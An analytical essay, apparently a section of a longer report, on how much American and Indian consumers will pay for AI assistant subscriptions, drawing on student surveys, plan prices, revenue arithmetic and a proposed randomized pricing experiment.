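*Generative AI in Higher Education* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) reports a survey of 634 students at Middlebury College, a selective college in Vermont, from December 2024 to February 2025. Of these students, 82.7% used generative AI that semester, but only 11.4% of those users paid for it, or about 9% of all the students surveyed. A slightly larger share of users, 12.7%, had the paid version of ChatGPT, perhaps because some shared an account. Only 10% knew that the college gave them Microsoft Copilot for free.

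Contractor and Reyes cite a survey at Harvard in which 29.7% of AI users paid, and a survey of students in many countries in which 11.4% of ChatGPT users had access to a paid version, the same share as at Middlebury. The gap between Harvard and Middlebury suggests that selective colleges can differ a great deal. Students are a poor guide to the general public because they have a lot of writing to do and little money, but the older data show that people can use AI every week without paying for it.

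There is little evidence on willingness to pay by country, and prices are a better guide. OpenAI launched Go in India at about $4.60 a month, or $55 a year, which was nearly 2% of India's income per person of roughly $3,000. The American version, at $8 a month, costs about 0.1% of income per person in the United States. Relative to income, the Indian plan was some 17 times as expensive, though its dollar price was little more than half the American one. An even lower price might bring in many more Indian subscribers, but the chips needed to serve each of them would cost the same as for anyone else. For American households, cheap plans abroad are mainly evidence that companies can serve a light user for under $5 a month.

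### A price for most households

These studies suggest that only a minority would pay $20. If most American households are ever to pay separately for an assistant, the price will probably have to be nearer $5. That is the median Wheeler and colleagues found for a single kind of help, and almost exactly what Google charges for AI Plus. Even $5 may be too much for people who only chat, since the free versions already give them most of what they want.

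A low price is less attractive to the seller. Suppose someone who mainly chats costs $2 a month to serve, as in the earlier estimate. The company earns $18 a month from that person on a $20 plan and $3 on a $5 plan. If it sells both, it loses $15 a month for each subscriber who moves down, so it needs five new $5 subscribers to make up for each one. If 6% of households pay $20 and a third of them move down, another 10% of households would have to sign up for the $5 plan for the company to break even.

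Bank of America's analysts are much more optimistic and think the US consumer market could grow to $75 billion a year. That averages $48 a month for each of 130 million households, while $5 a month from each would bring in less than $8 billion a year. Their figure is plausible only if agents become worth far more to ordinary people than chatbots are today, or if a large minority buys $100 plans. Neither has happened yet, though the number of paying households was growing quickly in early 2026.

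An AI company could largely settle what people are willing to pay with a price experiment. It would randomly offer free users in the United States the same plan at $5, $10, $15 or $20, charge those who accepted, and guarantee the price for a year. Everyone in a household would have to see the same price, or people would sign up through whoever got the lowest one. The company would then compare how many people subscribed at each price, how much they used the plan and how many were still paying twelve months later.

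The experiment would need only about 8,000 people at each price to reliably tell a 5% sign-up rate from a 6% one, a tiny number for a service with more than a billion weekly users. A $5 price would bring in more revenue than a $20 price if it attracted more than four times as many subscribers. If each subscriber cost $2 to serve, it would have to attract more than six times as many to bring in more profit.

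The company should also vary the free version, giving some people in each price group tighter limits or no agent. Comparing those groups would show how much of the reluctance to pay comes from the price and how much from having a good free alternative. AI companies have probably run parts of this experiment already, since online businesses often test prices, but no large one has published the results.
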